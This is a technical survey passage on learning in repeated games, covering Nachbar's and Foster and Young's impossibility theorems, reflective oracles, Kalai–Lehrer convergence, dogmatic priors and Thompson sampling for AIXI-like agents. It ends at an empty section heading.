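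Partial knowledge can support cooperation if the hypotheses describe how the other agent responds, even if they don't describe how it reaches its decisions. Suppose an agent has learned only that the other cooperates with probability at least 0.9 after a round in which the agent cooperated. By always cooperating, the agent can guarantee an average payoff of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 per round from the second round on, while always defecting guarantees only 1.

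### The price of an incomplete description

An incomplete description of the world reduces an agent's reward only if the missing detail would change the agent's action. AIXI would soon win every round against an opponent that alternates between heads and tails, but an agent whose hypotheses cover only the overall frequency of heads can guarantee winning no more than half. If the probability of heads instead varies between 0.6 and 1, the agent would gain nothing from knowing it more precisely, because heads is always the better choice.

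Kosoy acknowledges that her benchmark is weaker than the usual one for adversarial bandits, which compares the agent with the best fixed action in hindsight. Aryal and colleagues show how large the difference can be. In one of their tests, the agent knows only that the first action gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. It always takes the second, which guarantees a probability of at least 0.4. If the true probabilities are 0.7 for the first action and 0.4 for the second, the agent's chance of a reward is 0.3 lower than it could be in every round, and it never switches. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct, because an adversary could make the first action look attractive and then lower its reward once the agent switched.

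Another of their experiments measures how much reward an agent loses by being cautious. One action gives a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, but in risky worlds the first action occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. Each agent must learn which action is which. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The table shows median total regret when the Bayesian agent always takes the action that looks best to it.

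| True share of risky worlds | Bayesian agent's prior for a risky world | Bayesian regret | Infra-Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but far worse than one that correctly expects safety. Its advantage therefore depends on how much one trusts the Bayesian agent's prior, which the experiment can't determine.

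Appel and Kosoy reply more generally that several hypotheses can be true at once. "Heads has probability at least 0.6" and "heads and tails alternate" can both be hypotheses, and the second is a set with a single member. An agent with low regret on every hypothesis in its class does at least about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. So if the class contains the alternating pattern, the agent learns to win nearly every round against it. The remaining loss comes from patterns outside the class, and a larger class takes longer to learn and may be harder to compute with.

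They also explain why they don't measure regret against the best policy in hindsight. In some worlds where actions have lasting effects within an episode, any learner's regret by that measure must grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Regret against the best guaranteed reward avoids this problem.

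## Whether the impossibility theorems rule out a solution

The class of reflective policies contains best responses to its own members, which seems to contradict two theorems from game theory. John Nachbar, and later Dean Foster and Peyton Young, proved that in many games Bayesian agents cannot both predict each other and respond optimally. If all the proofs are correct, the reflective class must violate a premise of each theorem. It then matters whether a reasonable agent could do without that premise.

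### Four conditions that cannot hold together

Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalises a theorem of his from 1997. Two agents know the repeated game they are playing, see each other's actions and have beliefs about each other's policies. Nachbar asks whether the policies they consider possible can meet certain conditions, which Wyeth and colleagues list as four:

- **Learnability.** If both agents use policies from the class, each learns to predict the other's next action. When the other agent randomises, it is enough to learn the right probabilities.
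- **Caution and symmetry.** The class also contains simple variations on its policies, such as the policy that shows tails wherever the original shows heads, or one that replaces both with heads. The other agent's class contains these variations too.
- **Purity.** For every policy that randomises, the class contains a deterministic companion. The companion only takes actions to which the original gives more than some fixed probability.
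- **Consistency.** Each agent's class contains a best response to its beliefs, or at least a policy that comes as close to one as desired.

The middle two conditions are meant to capture prudence. An agent that considers a policy possible should not rule out trivial variations on it. Any class defined by a standard limit on complexity, such as the class of all policies that remember only the last five rounds, meets both conditions.

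The theorem rules out any combination of beliefs and classes that meets all four conditions in games such as matching pennies or the battle of the sexes. If the agents are impatient enough, it covers every game in which neither agent has a weakly dominant action, meaning one that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. Defection is dominant in the prisoner's dilemma, so the theorem does not apply to the small class that Kalai and Lehrer used there.

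### The argument in matching pennies

*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003), an earlier version of the paper, gives the full proof. Suppose agent 1, who wins if the coins match, has a deterministic policy. By caution and symmetry, agent 2's class contains a policy that does the same calculation and shows the opposite side of its coin. Nachbar calls this the "evil twin" of agent 1's policy.

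Agent 1 loses every round against its evil twin. By learnability, it comes to expect this, so it values its own policy at about 0, although tossing a fair coin would be worth 1/2. A best response must be optimal after every history the agent considers possible, and learnability requires agent 1 to consider this history of losses possible. So no deterministic policy in the class is a best response.

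Purity extends the argument to policies that randomise. If such a policy is a best response, it randomises only between equally good actions, so its deterministic companion is also a best response. But the companion cannot be a best response because it has an evil twin, so the randomising policy cannot be one either.

Allowing nearly optimal policies does not avoid the impossibility. Suppose each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and the companion takes only actions that the original takes with probability above 0.4. Nachbar shows that the companion falls short of the optimum by at most 1/(0.1 × 0.4) = 25 times as much as the original does. Against the evil twin, the companion eventually falls short by about 0.5, so the original must at some point fall short by about 0.02 or more.

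Different classes give up different conditions in repeated matching pennies:

| Class of policies | Learnability | Caution and symmetry | Purity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same probability of heads in every round | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Only "toss a fair coin in every round" | yes | no | no | yes |
| All policies | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Reflective policies | yes | yes | no | yes |

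In the first row, each agent is sure that its opponent's probability of heads never changes, and it estimates that probability from past rounds. Its own choices therefore depend on past rounds, which it rules out for its opponent. Nachbar compares this to each agent being certain that it is more sophisticated than the other. The second row describes an equilibrium in which the agents have nothing to learn.

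### A policy with no deterministic companion

Leike had already devoted a section of his thesis to the impossibility results. Wyeth and colleagues showed in 2024 that the reflective class violates purity. Their argument uses a policy that disagrees at some point with each deterministic policy in the class.

The programs that can consult the oracle can be numbered. In round $t$, the policy asks the oracle whether program $t$ would show heads with probability above 1/2 after the current history. It shows tails if the answer is yes and heads if the answer is no. This takes one query, so the policy is in the class. Any deterministic policy in the class is carried out by some program $t$. Because that program is deterministic, the oracle must answer correctly in round $t$, and the first policy is certain to show the other side of the coin. The deterministic policy therefore takes an action to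 which the first policy gives probability zero, so it cannot be the companion that purity requires.

Ordinary random programs cannot avoid the impossibility theorems in this way. If a program always produces an output, a second program can calculate the first's probabilities of heads and tails to within 0.1 by trying out all the possible coin flips, and then choose the side with the higher estimate. The second program is deterministic and always picks a side that the first picks with probability at least 0.4. Nachbar's 1997 paper proved that the class of policies computed by programs with random devices fails, at least for very impatient agents.

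With the oracle, the estimates can be random. If a policy shows heads with probability exactly 1/2, a binary search for that probability starts at the threshold 1/2, where the oracle may give either reply. The search then ends just below 1/2 in some runs and just above it in others, so the rounded result is also random.

Nachbar notes that the theorem still holds if the companion is not strictly deterministic but may tremble, taking its intended action with a probability slightly below 1. The reflective class fails this weaker condition too. If program $t$ shows heads with any probability above 1/2 in round $t$, the oracle's reply is definite, and the policy constructed above shows tails with certainty.

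This reply addresses much of Nachbar's question, which was whether agents can learn to play an equilibrium without assuming most of it at the start. He concluded that beliefs that are both learnable and consistent must exclude some policies that a cautious agent would allow. The reflective class contains every computable policy, deterministic or stochastic, so it excludes far less than an equilibrium does.

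The class does exclude one important kind of opponent. A reflective AIXI that always showed heads when its two actions were tied would be just as rational, by its own beliefs, as one that let the oracle choose. But as explained earlier, such a policy is typically outside the class, so its opponent has no hypothesis that matches it. The agents therefore start with a shared way of breaking ties, which is a small part of the coordination that Nachbar said had to come from somewhere.

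### Random changes to the rewards

*On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) studies agents that are uncertain about each other's rewards. Each agent's rewards change by a small random amount, which is drawn from a continuous distribution and known only to that agent. Foster and Young prove that in some games, perfectly rational agents fail to learn to predict each other under this uncertainty. As Wyeth and colleagues state the theorem, this happens for almost every draw, and play also fails to converge to a Nash equilibrium.

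One changed reward in matching pennies shows the idea. Agent 1 now gets $1-d$ for matching on heads, where $d$ is a random number between 0 and 0.01. It cares only about the current round and believes that agent 2 will show heads with probability $p$. It expects $p(1-d)$ from heads and $1-p$ from tails, and these are equal only if

$$p=\frac{1}{2-d}.$$

If $d$ is 0.004, agent 1 is indifferent only if $p$ is exactly 0.501002…. Agent 1's prior and the history determine $p$, and the prior does not depend on $d$. There are only countably many finite histories, so $p$ can take only countably many values, and each produces a tie for at most one value of $d$. If $d$ is drawn from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 it equals none of these values, so agent 1 is never indifferent and never randomises.

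If agent 2's rewards vary in the same way, it never randomises either. The two agents then cannot both predict each other, like the two simplified AIXIs earlier. Foster and Young describe a feedback loop in which an agent responds to what it observes and so invalidates its opponent's prediction. In a positive fraction of all rounds, the predicted probability of some action is far from the true one.

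Some economists think this asks too much of prediction. The survey *Belief Learning* explains that an agent's private rewards can fully determine its actions, even though the actions look random to everyone else. Suppose agent 1 shows heads if $d$ is in the lower half of the range that its earlier coins have left open, and tails otherwise. After ten rounds, agent 2 has narrowed $d$ to 1/1,024 of the original range. Both halves of that range are still equally likely, so the best forecast for round eleven is still 1/2. Agent 2 has used all its evidence, although someone who knew $d$ could predict every coin.

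In *The Truth is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Yaw Nyarko argues that the right solution concept for such games is an equilibrium of the agents' beliefs instead of their "true" policies. On that view, many paradoxes about learning disappear. Foster and Young's theorem remains true, but it concerns a stricter kind of success.

### Whether the oracle can restore the tie

Wyeth and colleagues reply that the theorem's premise cannot hold in their setting. Their class is countable, with positive prior weight on every member, so it cannot include rewards changed by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the oracle can make two actions tie exactly. How it completes the programs in the agents' mixture affects $p$ and can move it to the value where heads and tails are worth the same.

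The oracle's freedom is not enough by itself. Two versions of agent 1 that use the same mixture, one with $d=0.004$ and one with $d=0.006$, need $p$ to be about 0.50100 and 0.50150 respectively to be indifferent. The mixture gives a single $p$ after any given history, so at most one of them can be indifferent after that history. For both to end up randomising, they must first act differently so that their histories differ.

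This can happen if every possible value of $d$ has positive prior probability, because an opponent can then learn to predict as well as if it knew the value. *Belief Learning* gives the corresponding result for economics. If the realised rewards are those of matching pennies and had positive prior probability, agents that respond optimally and learn to predict each other end up choosing heads and tails evenly. Under a continuous distribution, every value has probability zero, and the opponent can keep narrowing the range of possible values forever. The reply therefore depends largely on the class being countable.

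How much the restriction to a countable class matters depends on which rewards one thinks agents can have. The class covers every game whose rewards a program can calculate to any desired precision, so the restriction matters little for a theory of agents defined by programs. But a countable set of numbers has measure zero, so a number drawn from a continuous distribution is almost never in it. The forum post *fixed points in mortal population games* summarises Foster and Young's theorem as a proof that learning fails except in a set of games of measure zero. The computable games fit within such an exception, so the reflective construction does not contradict the theorem's claim about almost all games. Foster and Young also conclude only that agents cannot learn to predict each other from observed actions alone, whereas reflective agents also have the oracle.

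Relaxing the assumption of perfect rationality weakens the theorem more directly. If heads is worth 0.001 more than tails, an agent that chooses each half the time loses only 0.0005 per round on average. An agent that accepts such small losses can randomise even when the options are not exactly tied. Nachbar's theorem still applies to such agents because it also covers nearly optimal policies.

### Positive results from economics

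Neither theorem shows that learning agents must fail to reach equilibrium in every game. *Belief Learning* stresses that Nachbar's result is about which beliefs one can construct, not about convergence. Its example is fictitious play, where each agent uses the frequencies of its opponent's past actions to forecast the next one. A version with slightly suboptimal replies converges to approximate equilibrium in every zero-sum game, including matching pennies, even though each agent's beliefs rule out the way the other behaves.

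Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar's learnability condition is too demanding. In the coordination game that pays 1 if both agents choose high, 0.5 if both choose low and nothing otherwise, the evil twin of "always high" is "always low", which leaves both agents with nothing. A rational opponent that had learned to predict agent 1 would not play this strategy, so Norman sees no reason to require that agent 1 could learn to predict it. He requires only that agents can learn the play that results when both respond nearly optimally to their beliefs.

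This change shrinks the set of problematic games. Both theorems compare the reward an agent can count on from a single fixed action with its minmax reward. The minmax reward is what the agent gets if the opponent chooses the most damaging probabilities and the agent replies optimally to them. For the fixed action, Nachbar assumes the opponent responds in the most damaging way, while Norman assumes it responds in its own interest. The impossibility argument applies if the reward from the fixed action is below the minmax reward.

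| Game | Best fixed action, worst response | Best fixed action, self-interested response | Minmax reward | Impossibility results that apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | Nachbar's and Norman's |
| Coordination game | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | Nachbar's only |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | 1 | neither |

Norman's own impossibility result also requires impatient agents. He gives examples of successful learning in games the result does not cover. In one, the agents play a coordination game and know that neither policy depends on more than a certain number of recent rounds. Each starts with a uniform prior over such policies. They can randomise until their actions match and then keep matching, so play eventually approximates a Nash equilibrium. Sequences in which they never match have probability zero under this behaviour, so it does not matter that the agents would respond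 badly to them.

A uniform prior over a continuous range of policies gives each policy probability zero, so these agents do not have a grain of truth in the strict sense. They still learn because the policies close to the true one together have positive probability. Those policies must stay close to the true one for the whole game, which requires the agents to know a limit on memory. Reflective agents need no such limit because their countable class lets them give the true policy itself positive probability.

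Norman also describes two results that Yuichi Noguchi published in 2015. One is that some prior lets an agent learn to predict every policy of finite complexity. The other concerns agents whose choices are only approximately optimal and vary smoothly with the estimated values. With carefully chosen priors and a condition on complexity, such agents converge to approximate equilibrium in any finite game with slightly perturbed rewards. Under these priors, the agents expect a learning procedure in which agents search at random for hypotheses and test them statistically.

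These results need no shared oracle, which makes them easier to apply to agents that could exist, but Norman restricts the games and the agents' memory, and Noguchi gives up exact optimisation. In unperturbed matching pennies, the reflective class allows beliefs that cover every computable opponent and still contains exact best responses to them. Neither Norman's result nor Noguchi's provides both. Norman regards equilibria in which every action has positive probability as the remaining hard case for Bayesian learning, and the reflective construction depends most on its oracle in those equilibria.

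## Whether the agents learn to play an equilibrium

Reflective agents can have correct hypotheses about one another and compute best responses to their beliefs. They might still fail to learn an equilibrium, because an agent only gets evidence about the actions it takes. Agents that don't know the game they are playing must learn about it as well as each other. This requires trying actions to see their effects, which a Bayesian agent may judge too dangerous.

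### A grain of truth in a known game

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) consider a game that the same agents repeat forever. After each round, every agent sees what the others did, and its reward for that round depends only on that round's actions. It knows its own rewards but need not know anyone else's. It has independent beliefs about each of the other agents' policies, and it maximises its expected discounted reward given those beliefs. Any event with positive probability under the actual policies must also have positive probability under each agent's beliefs. This holds if each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth.

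Under these conditions the agents learn to predict each other. Let $Q(h)$ be the true probability of a history $h$ and $P(h)$ the probability that an agent's prior gives it. If the truth has prior weight $w$, the ratio $L(h)=P(h)/Q(h)$ never falls below $w$, by dominance. On average over what may happen next, the ratio also never rises. A positive quantity that never rises on average must converge with probability 1, so new observations eventually hardly change the ratio. But for any continuation $x$ of the history,

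$$\frac{L(hx)}{L(h)}=\frac{P(x\mid h)}{Q(x\mid h)},$$

which is the agent's forecast divided by the true probability. Once the ratio has settled, the forecasts must therefore be nearly correct, however many rounds they cover.

An agent can predict another agent's actions correctly without learning its policy. Suppose A and B play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and both always cooperate. A is 99 per cent sure that B would respond to a single defection by defecting forever, and assigns 1 per cent to B overlooking it. B would in fact overlook it. Both hypotheses predict the same actions as long as A cooperates, so A's probabilities never change. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, A's weighted average payoff from cooperating is 3. A expects an average of at most 0.99 × 1.4 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.44 from defecting, so it keeps cooperating and never learns that a single defection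 would have raised its average to 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.2.

A's policy is not a best response to B's, but the two would also cooperate permanently in a Nash equilibrium where B does punish defection forever. In general, such an equilibrium can be built from policies that match the real ones until an agent deviates, after which the others respond as that agent expected them to. The deviating agent already took this response into account when it chose its policy, so it cannot gain by deviating. The theorem assumes that all actions are visible because everyone has to see who deviated. The beliefs about different agents must be independent so that each of them can carry out its part of the response separately.

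### What it means to resemble an equilibrium

Wyeth and colleagues show that reflective agents that use the policy mixture ζ as their beliefs about every opponent meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions in every infinitely repeated game with computable rewards. So for every ε > 0, with probability 1, there is a time after which the agents play "ε-like" an ε-Nash equilibrium.

The term compares the probability distribution over futures under the agents' actual policies, given the history so far, with the distribution under some ε-Nash equilibrium. The two are close if some set of futures has probability above 1 − ε under both, and the probabilities they give to any event within this set differ by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. When ε is 0.01, the futures outside the set have a total probability of less than 1 per cent, and the two distributions agree to within 1 per cent on the probability of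 any event inside it.

This is a strict standard because it covers the whole infinite future. A coin that lands heads 50.1 per cent of the time does not resemble a fair coin in this sense, because their long-run frequencies are certain to differ. The theorem nevertheless allows an agent to show heads 50.1 per cent of the time in matching pennies, because that policy is part of an ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε of 0.001 or more. Kalai and Lehrer left open whether play must also come to resemble an exact equilibrium. Levy (2015), in *Limits to rational learning*, answered that it need not, since play can remain as distinguishable from every exact equilibrium as the 50.1 per cent coin is from a fair one.

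How evenly the agents must choose in any one round depends on their patience. Suppose agent 1 shows heads with probability $\tfrac12+d$ in the current round, and each round counts γ times as much as the one before. Agent 2 could show tails now and toss a fair coin in later rounds, which is worth $\tfrac12+(1-\gamma)d$. In an ε-Nash equilibrium agent 2 gets at least that much minus ε. Agent 1 gets at least $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$, because it too could toss a fair coin. The two values always add up to 1, so

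$$d\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

If ε is 0.001 and γ is 0.9, the probability of heads can be anywhere from 48 to 52 per cent. If γ is close to 0, it must be between about 49.8 and 50.2 per cent, which agrees with Wyeth and colleagues' remark that very impatient agents approximately play the equilibrium of a single round.

In their 2016 paper, Leike and colleagues concluded from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem that each agent's own policy becomes an ε-best response. The example of A and B contradicts this, because A stays 0.2 below what it could get from the real B, however long they play. The theorem supports only the later paper's weaker claim about what the agents actually do.

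### Random play without a reason to randomise

A Bayesian agent never needs to randomise, yet reflective agents playing matching pennies end up choosing almost evenly between heads and tails. Each comes to predict the other accurately, and if one agent's next choice were predictable, the other would exploit it. Reflective agents randomise only in exact ties, and policies that always break ties the same way are typically outside the class. The learning process must therefore lead the agents to such ties, although neither agent is trying to be unpredictable.

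The theorem also doesn't imply that agents should play an equilibrium from the start. Wyeth and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent whose opponent in rock, paper, scissors has usually chosen rock in similar games. The agent should choose paper, whereas the equilibrium strategy in classical game theory is to pick each move a third of the time. They see no convincing reason for an agent to begin with an equilibrium policy when the agents' policies are private.

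### How long learning takes

The agents cannot use the theorem to determine when they have reached the time after which play is ε-like an equilibrium. By the earlier error bound, an agent whose subjective environment has prior weight $2^{-1000}$ makes forecasts that are off by 0.1 or more in at most about 34,700 rounds on average, but those rounds can come at any time. For example, an opponent that cooperates for a million rounds and then defects forever may cause a large error in round 1,000,001.

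*The speed of rational learning* (1999) shows how fast an agent's forecasts improve if its beliefs rule out nothing that can happen. Forecast errors shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$, except in a set of rounds whose share of all rounds tends to zero. The typical error therefore falls by a factor of ten between rounds 100 and 10,000, but the result does not exclude a large error in a late round.

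Kalai and Lehrer's result also requires the game to go on forever. Sandroni and Werlang's *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* shows that their condition does not imply approximate equilibrium play in games with a long but finite horizon. Sandroni (2000) found the first necessary and sufficient conditions for Bayesian learning to lead to equilibrium. He also showed that the original condition, although it restricts beliefs strongly, rules out no observable behaviour that is consistent with equilibrium in the long run.

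### Dogmatic priors

An agent that doesn't know the game can have false beliefs about its own rewards as well as about other agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much damage this can do. They choose any computable policy π and define an environment ν that behaves like the ordinary mixture ξ for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it reward 0 forever. They then form a new mixture,

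$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

The resulting prior is called dogmatic. The normalized weights of ν and ξ are $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. The two make identical predictions while the agent follows π, so the evidence it collects by doing so cannot change these weights. Departing from π can earn reward only in the ξ part, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. If ε is 0.1, the agent is 91 per cent sure that any departure leads to permanent zero reward, and it values a departure at no more than 0.091. It therefore follows π as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so.

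This prior gives positive weight to every environment in AIXI's class, so all the theorems about prediction still apply. The agent correctly predicts everything it sees and never tests the belief that keeps it obedient. Leike and Hutter conclude that for any computable policy and any margin of error, some universal prior keeps AIXI's performance within that margin of the policy's in every environment.

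Leike and colleagues have two reflective agents with dogmatic priors play repeated matching pennies. Neither agent knows the rules or that the other exists. Agent 1's dogma is to repeat heads, heads, tails, and agent 2's is to always show heads.

| Round | Agent 1 (wins if the coins match) | Agent 2 (wins if they differ) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 7, … | heads | heads | agent 1 |
| 2, 5, 8, … | heads | heads | agent 1 |
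| 3, 6, 9, … | tails | heads | agent 2 |

Agent 1 earns 2/3 per round on average and agent 2 earns 1/3. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, agent 1's value moves between 0.63 and 0.70 as the pattern repeats, and agent 2's between 0.30 and 0.37. Their estimates converge to these values, which are well above 0.1, though ε may have to be smaller than 0.1 so that neither agent expects less than ε while it is still learning. Both keep to their patterns forever, although agent 1 could win every round by always showing heads, and agent 2 could by repeating tails, tails, heads. Their play is far from any equilibrium, even though each agent has a grain of truth.

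Knowing the rules would prevent this failure, because Agent 2 would know that tails wins against heads and that no choice of coin leads to permanent zero reward. It could still be wrong about how its opponent would react, as A was about B, but Kalai and Lehrer's theorem allows such errors.

Few designers would choose a prior that puts 91 per cent of its weight on one contrived environment. The example proves that no convergence theorem can cover all Bayes-optimal agents in unknown games, but it doesn't show how agents with more natural priors would do. Those priors don't remove the problem entirely. Leike and Hutter cite a proof by Laurent Orseau that AIXI fails to learn optimal behaviour in some computable environments, because a Bayes-optimal agent explores too little.

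### Thompson sampling

The standard that AIXI fails to meet is asymptotic optimality. A policy π is asymptotically optimal in mean if, for every environment μ in the class,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\big]\to0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty ,$$

where $V^*_\mu$ is the best possible value and π produces the history. On-policy convergence only requires an agent to estimate its own value correctly. The dogmatic agent 2 does this, but it falls short of the best possible value by about 2/3 forever.

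Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, prove that a small change to the Bayesian agent is enough. Instead of maximising expected reward under the whole mixture, the agent repeats three steps:

1. Draw one environment ρ at random, with the probabilities that the agent currently gives to its hypotheses.
2. Follow an optimal policy for ρ for one effective horizon.
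3. Update the probabilities on everything that has happened, and return to step 1.

The effective horizon is the number of rounds it takes for the remaining discount weight to fall to a fraction ε of its current value. When each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, that fraction after $k$ rounds is $0.9^k$. Since $0.9^7$ is 0.478, more than half the weight lies in the next 7 rounds. The agent lets ε shrink towards zero over time, so it follows each draw for longer, from 44 rounds when ε is 0.01 to 66 when it is 0.001. This gives it time to complete plans that yield reward only after several steps.

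Suppose agent 2 now uses Thompson sampling against an opponent that keeps repeating heads, heads, tails. It initially assigns probability 10/11 to the dogma and 1/11 to a correct description of the game and the opponent. Each draw has a 1 in 11 chance of selecting the correct description. When it does, the agent shows tails against heads and wins, which refutes the dogma. The probability that the agent has not selected the correct description after 50 draws is $(10/11)^{50}$, or less than 1 per cent.

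The general proof uses the same idea. Any environment ρ that keeps a substantial probability must make accurate predictions under each policy the agent keeps trying. The agent keeps drawing both ρ and the true environment μ, so it keeps trying the optimal policies for both, $\pi^*_\rho$ and $\pi^*_\mu$. It follows that

$$V^*_\mu\;\approx\;V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\rho\;\le\;V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\rho\;\approx\;V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\mu .$$

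The inequality holds because no policy does better in ρ than the optimal policy for ρ. Following the optimal policy for the drawn environment is therefore nearly as good as following the optimal policy for the true one.

An agent using Thompson sampling can keep making mistakes forever. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 1/2 per round, while taking another action twice in a row might open a better source of reward. In the true world the source never opens, but the agent always gives some probability to worlds where it opens later, so it keeps checking, though less and less often. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's value halfway through each check is at most 0.405, while the best possible value at that point is 0.45. The expected gap still tends to zero because the checks become rare.

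### Convergence in unknown games

Leike and colleagues' 2016 theorem on the grain of truth, which Wyeth and colleagues restate, applies to any game that a program with access to the reflective oracle can generate. If every agent has a reflective policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean for the class of reflective environments, then for every ε, the probability that a given agent's policy is an ε-best response tends to 1 over time. The game need not consist of repeated rounds, and the agents need not see each other's actions or know that the others exist.

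The proof begins with the expected gap between each agent's value and the best possible value, which tends to zero because the agent's subjective environment is in the class. A gap that is small on average can only rarely be large. If the expected gap is 0.001 for each of two agents, the probability that a given agent's gap is 0.05 or more is at most 0.001/0.05, or 2 per cent. The probability that both agents are within 0.05 of a best response is therefore at least 96 per cent.

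The theorem covers agents that use Thompson sampling only if a program with the oracle can carry out their policy. Otherwise the agents would fall outside each other's hypothesis classes again. This is difficult partly because a policy chooses actions from the history alone, while a Thompson sampler must also remember which environment it drew. Wyeth and colleagues solve this by averaging over every environment the agent might have drawn. The program weights each environment by its probability at the time of the last draw and by how well the optimal policy for that environment explains the agent's actions since then.

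They also need a prior whose weights sum to exactly 1 and that a program can approximate to any precision, because a draw from Solomonoff's weights might never finish. The oracle's completion fills in missing probabilities for actions and percepts, but Thompson sampling needs the weights of individual hypotheses. If the oracle completed each weight separately, the results might not sum to 1. A designer can avoid the problem by numbering the programs and giving the $n$th one a weight of $2^{-n}$, but this abandons AIXI's measure of simplicity.

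With a limit-computable oracle, these policies are limit-computable too. One fixed set of limit-computable policies therefore converges to ε-best responses in every computable game.

| | Known game | Unknown game |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Bayes-optimal | Thompson sampling |
| Games covered | infinitely repeated, with all actions visible | every computable game |
| Prior | any that dominates the reflective policies | weights that add up to 1 and that a program can approximate to any precision |
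| What converges | play comes to resemble that of an ε-Nash equilibrium | each policy becomes an ε-best response |
| Type of convergence | with probability 1, permanent after some time | probability tends to 1, but lapses may recur |

Neither column shows how long convergence takes. The paper on Thompson sampling gives no convergence rate for general environments, and Leike and colleagues think concrete rates are probably impossible for such a large class.

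The agents may also respond badly after histories that never occur, because they have no chance to learn what would follow. They therefore approach an ordinary Nash equilibrium rather than a subgame-perfect one. Agents that know each other's policies can reach a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but Leike and colleagues regard the shortfall as unavoidable in an unknown game. A related agent called BayesExp spends some phases looking for the most informative experiences instead of the most reward, and it learns to predict the results of policies it doesn't normally follow, whereas Thompson sampling explores only policies that would be optimal in some environment it considers possible.

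### What exploration can destroy

Agent 2 escaped its dogma by testing it. If the dogma had been true, an agent with the same beliefs would have had a better than 99 per cent chance of reducing its reward to zero forever within 50 draws, while a Bayes-optimal agent would have stayed safe. An agent that does this can still be asymptotically optimal, because every policy is optimal once every action gives 0 forever. According to the paper on Thompson sampling, an asymptotically optimal agent even has to explore all the traps, since any of them might contain hidden treasure.

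Other agents can be traps of this kind. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, A assigns 99 per cent probability to an opponent that punishes defection forever and 1 per cent to one that overlooks a single defection. If the opponent does punish forever, A's probabilities stay the same while it cooperates, so every draw has a 1 per cent chance of selecting the forgiving opponent. When that happens, A defects and cooperation ends. This is certain to happen eventually and takes 100 draws on average. A then plays a best response by defecting forever, as the theorem guarantees, but it earns 1 per round instead of 3. The Bayes-optimal A would have kept cooperating.

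Leike and colleagues give a condition under which exploration loses little reward in the long run. An environment is recoverable if an agent that has behaved as badly as possible up to round $t$ can switch to the optimal policy and do almost as well from then on as an agent that behaved optimally throughout, with the difference tending to zero as $t$ grows. In recoverable environments, and with a suitable discount function, the average reward that Thompson sampling loses per round tends to zero.

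A constant discount factor such as 0.9 makes this condition hard to meet, because the agent always looks the same distance ahead and the environment has to allow ever faster recovery. The paper suggests discount weights proportional to $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, which make the agent more patient as it ages. At round 10,000, half the remaining weight lies in about the next 139 rounds, and at round one million, it lies in about the next 1,387. With a growing horizon, every environment with finitely many states is recoverable if the agent can get from any state to any other.

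That covers many games whose rules allow mistakes to be undone, but recoverability also depends on the other agents' policies. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has the same rules in every round, yet an opponent that never forgives makes A's subjective environment unrecoverable. A then loses 2 points in every later round, whatever the discount function.

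## Where a shared oracle would come from and which equilibrium it selects

The theorems about reflective agents assume that every agent consults the same reflective oracle. Many such oracles exist, and the same agents can reach different results depending on which one they share. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and find it hard to justify for separate agents.

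### Three oracles for one game

Take the earlier coordination game with its payoffs doubled, so that both agents get 2 if both choose high, 1 if both choose low and nothing if their choices differ. The agents know each other's programs, and each chooses with a single query about its program $E$. Let high be action 1 and divide the payoffs by 2, which makes them the same as agent 1's in uneven matching pennies. As in that game, if the other agent chooses high with probability $y$, $E$ outputs 1 with probability $\tfrac14+\tfrac{3y}{4}$, which is above 1/2 when $y$ is above 1/3. But $y$ is itself the probability that the oracle replies 1 to the other agent's query. Three sets of replies are consistent:

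| Oracle | Each agent chooses high with probability | $E$ outputs 1 with probability | Each agent's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High" oracle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "Low" oracle | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| "Mixed" oracle | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that every equilibrium comes from some reflective oracle, so all three oracles exist. The definition of a reflective oracle gives no basis for choosing the one that yields a payoff of 2 over the one that yields 2/3.

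The oracle can also affect agents that have to learn about each other. Suppose two very impatient agents use the policy mixture $\zeta$ as their belief about each other. In round one, the program behind $\zeta$ outputs high with probability 0.3, low with probability 0.5, and nothing with probability 0.2. The oracle divides the missing 0.2 between high and low, so the completed probability of high can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. If it is 0.32, both agents start with low, and if it is 0.4, both start with high. Their play will eventually resemble some equilibrium, but the convergence theorem doesn't determine which.

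### Agents with different oracles

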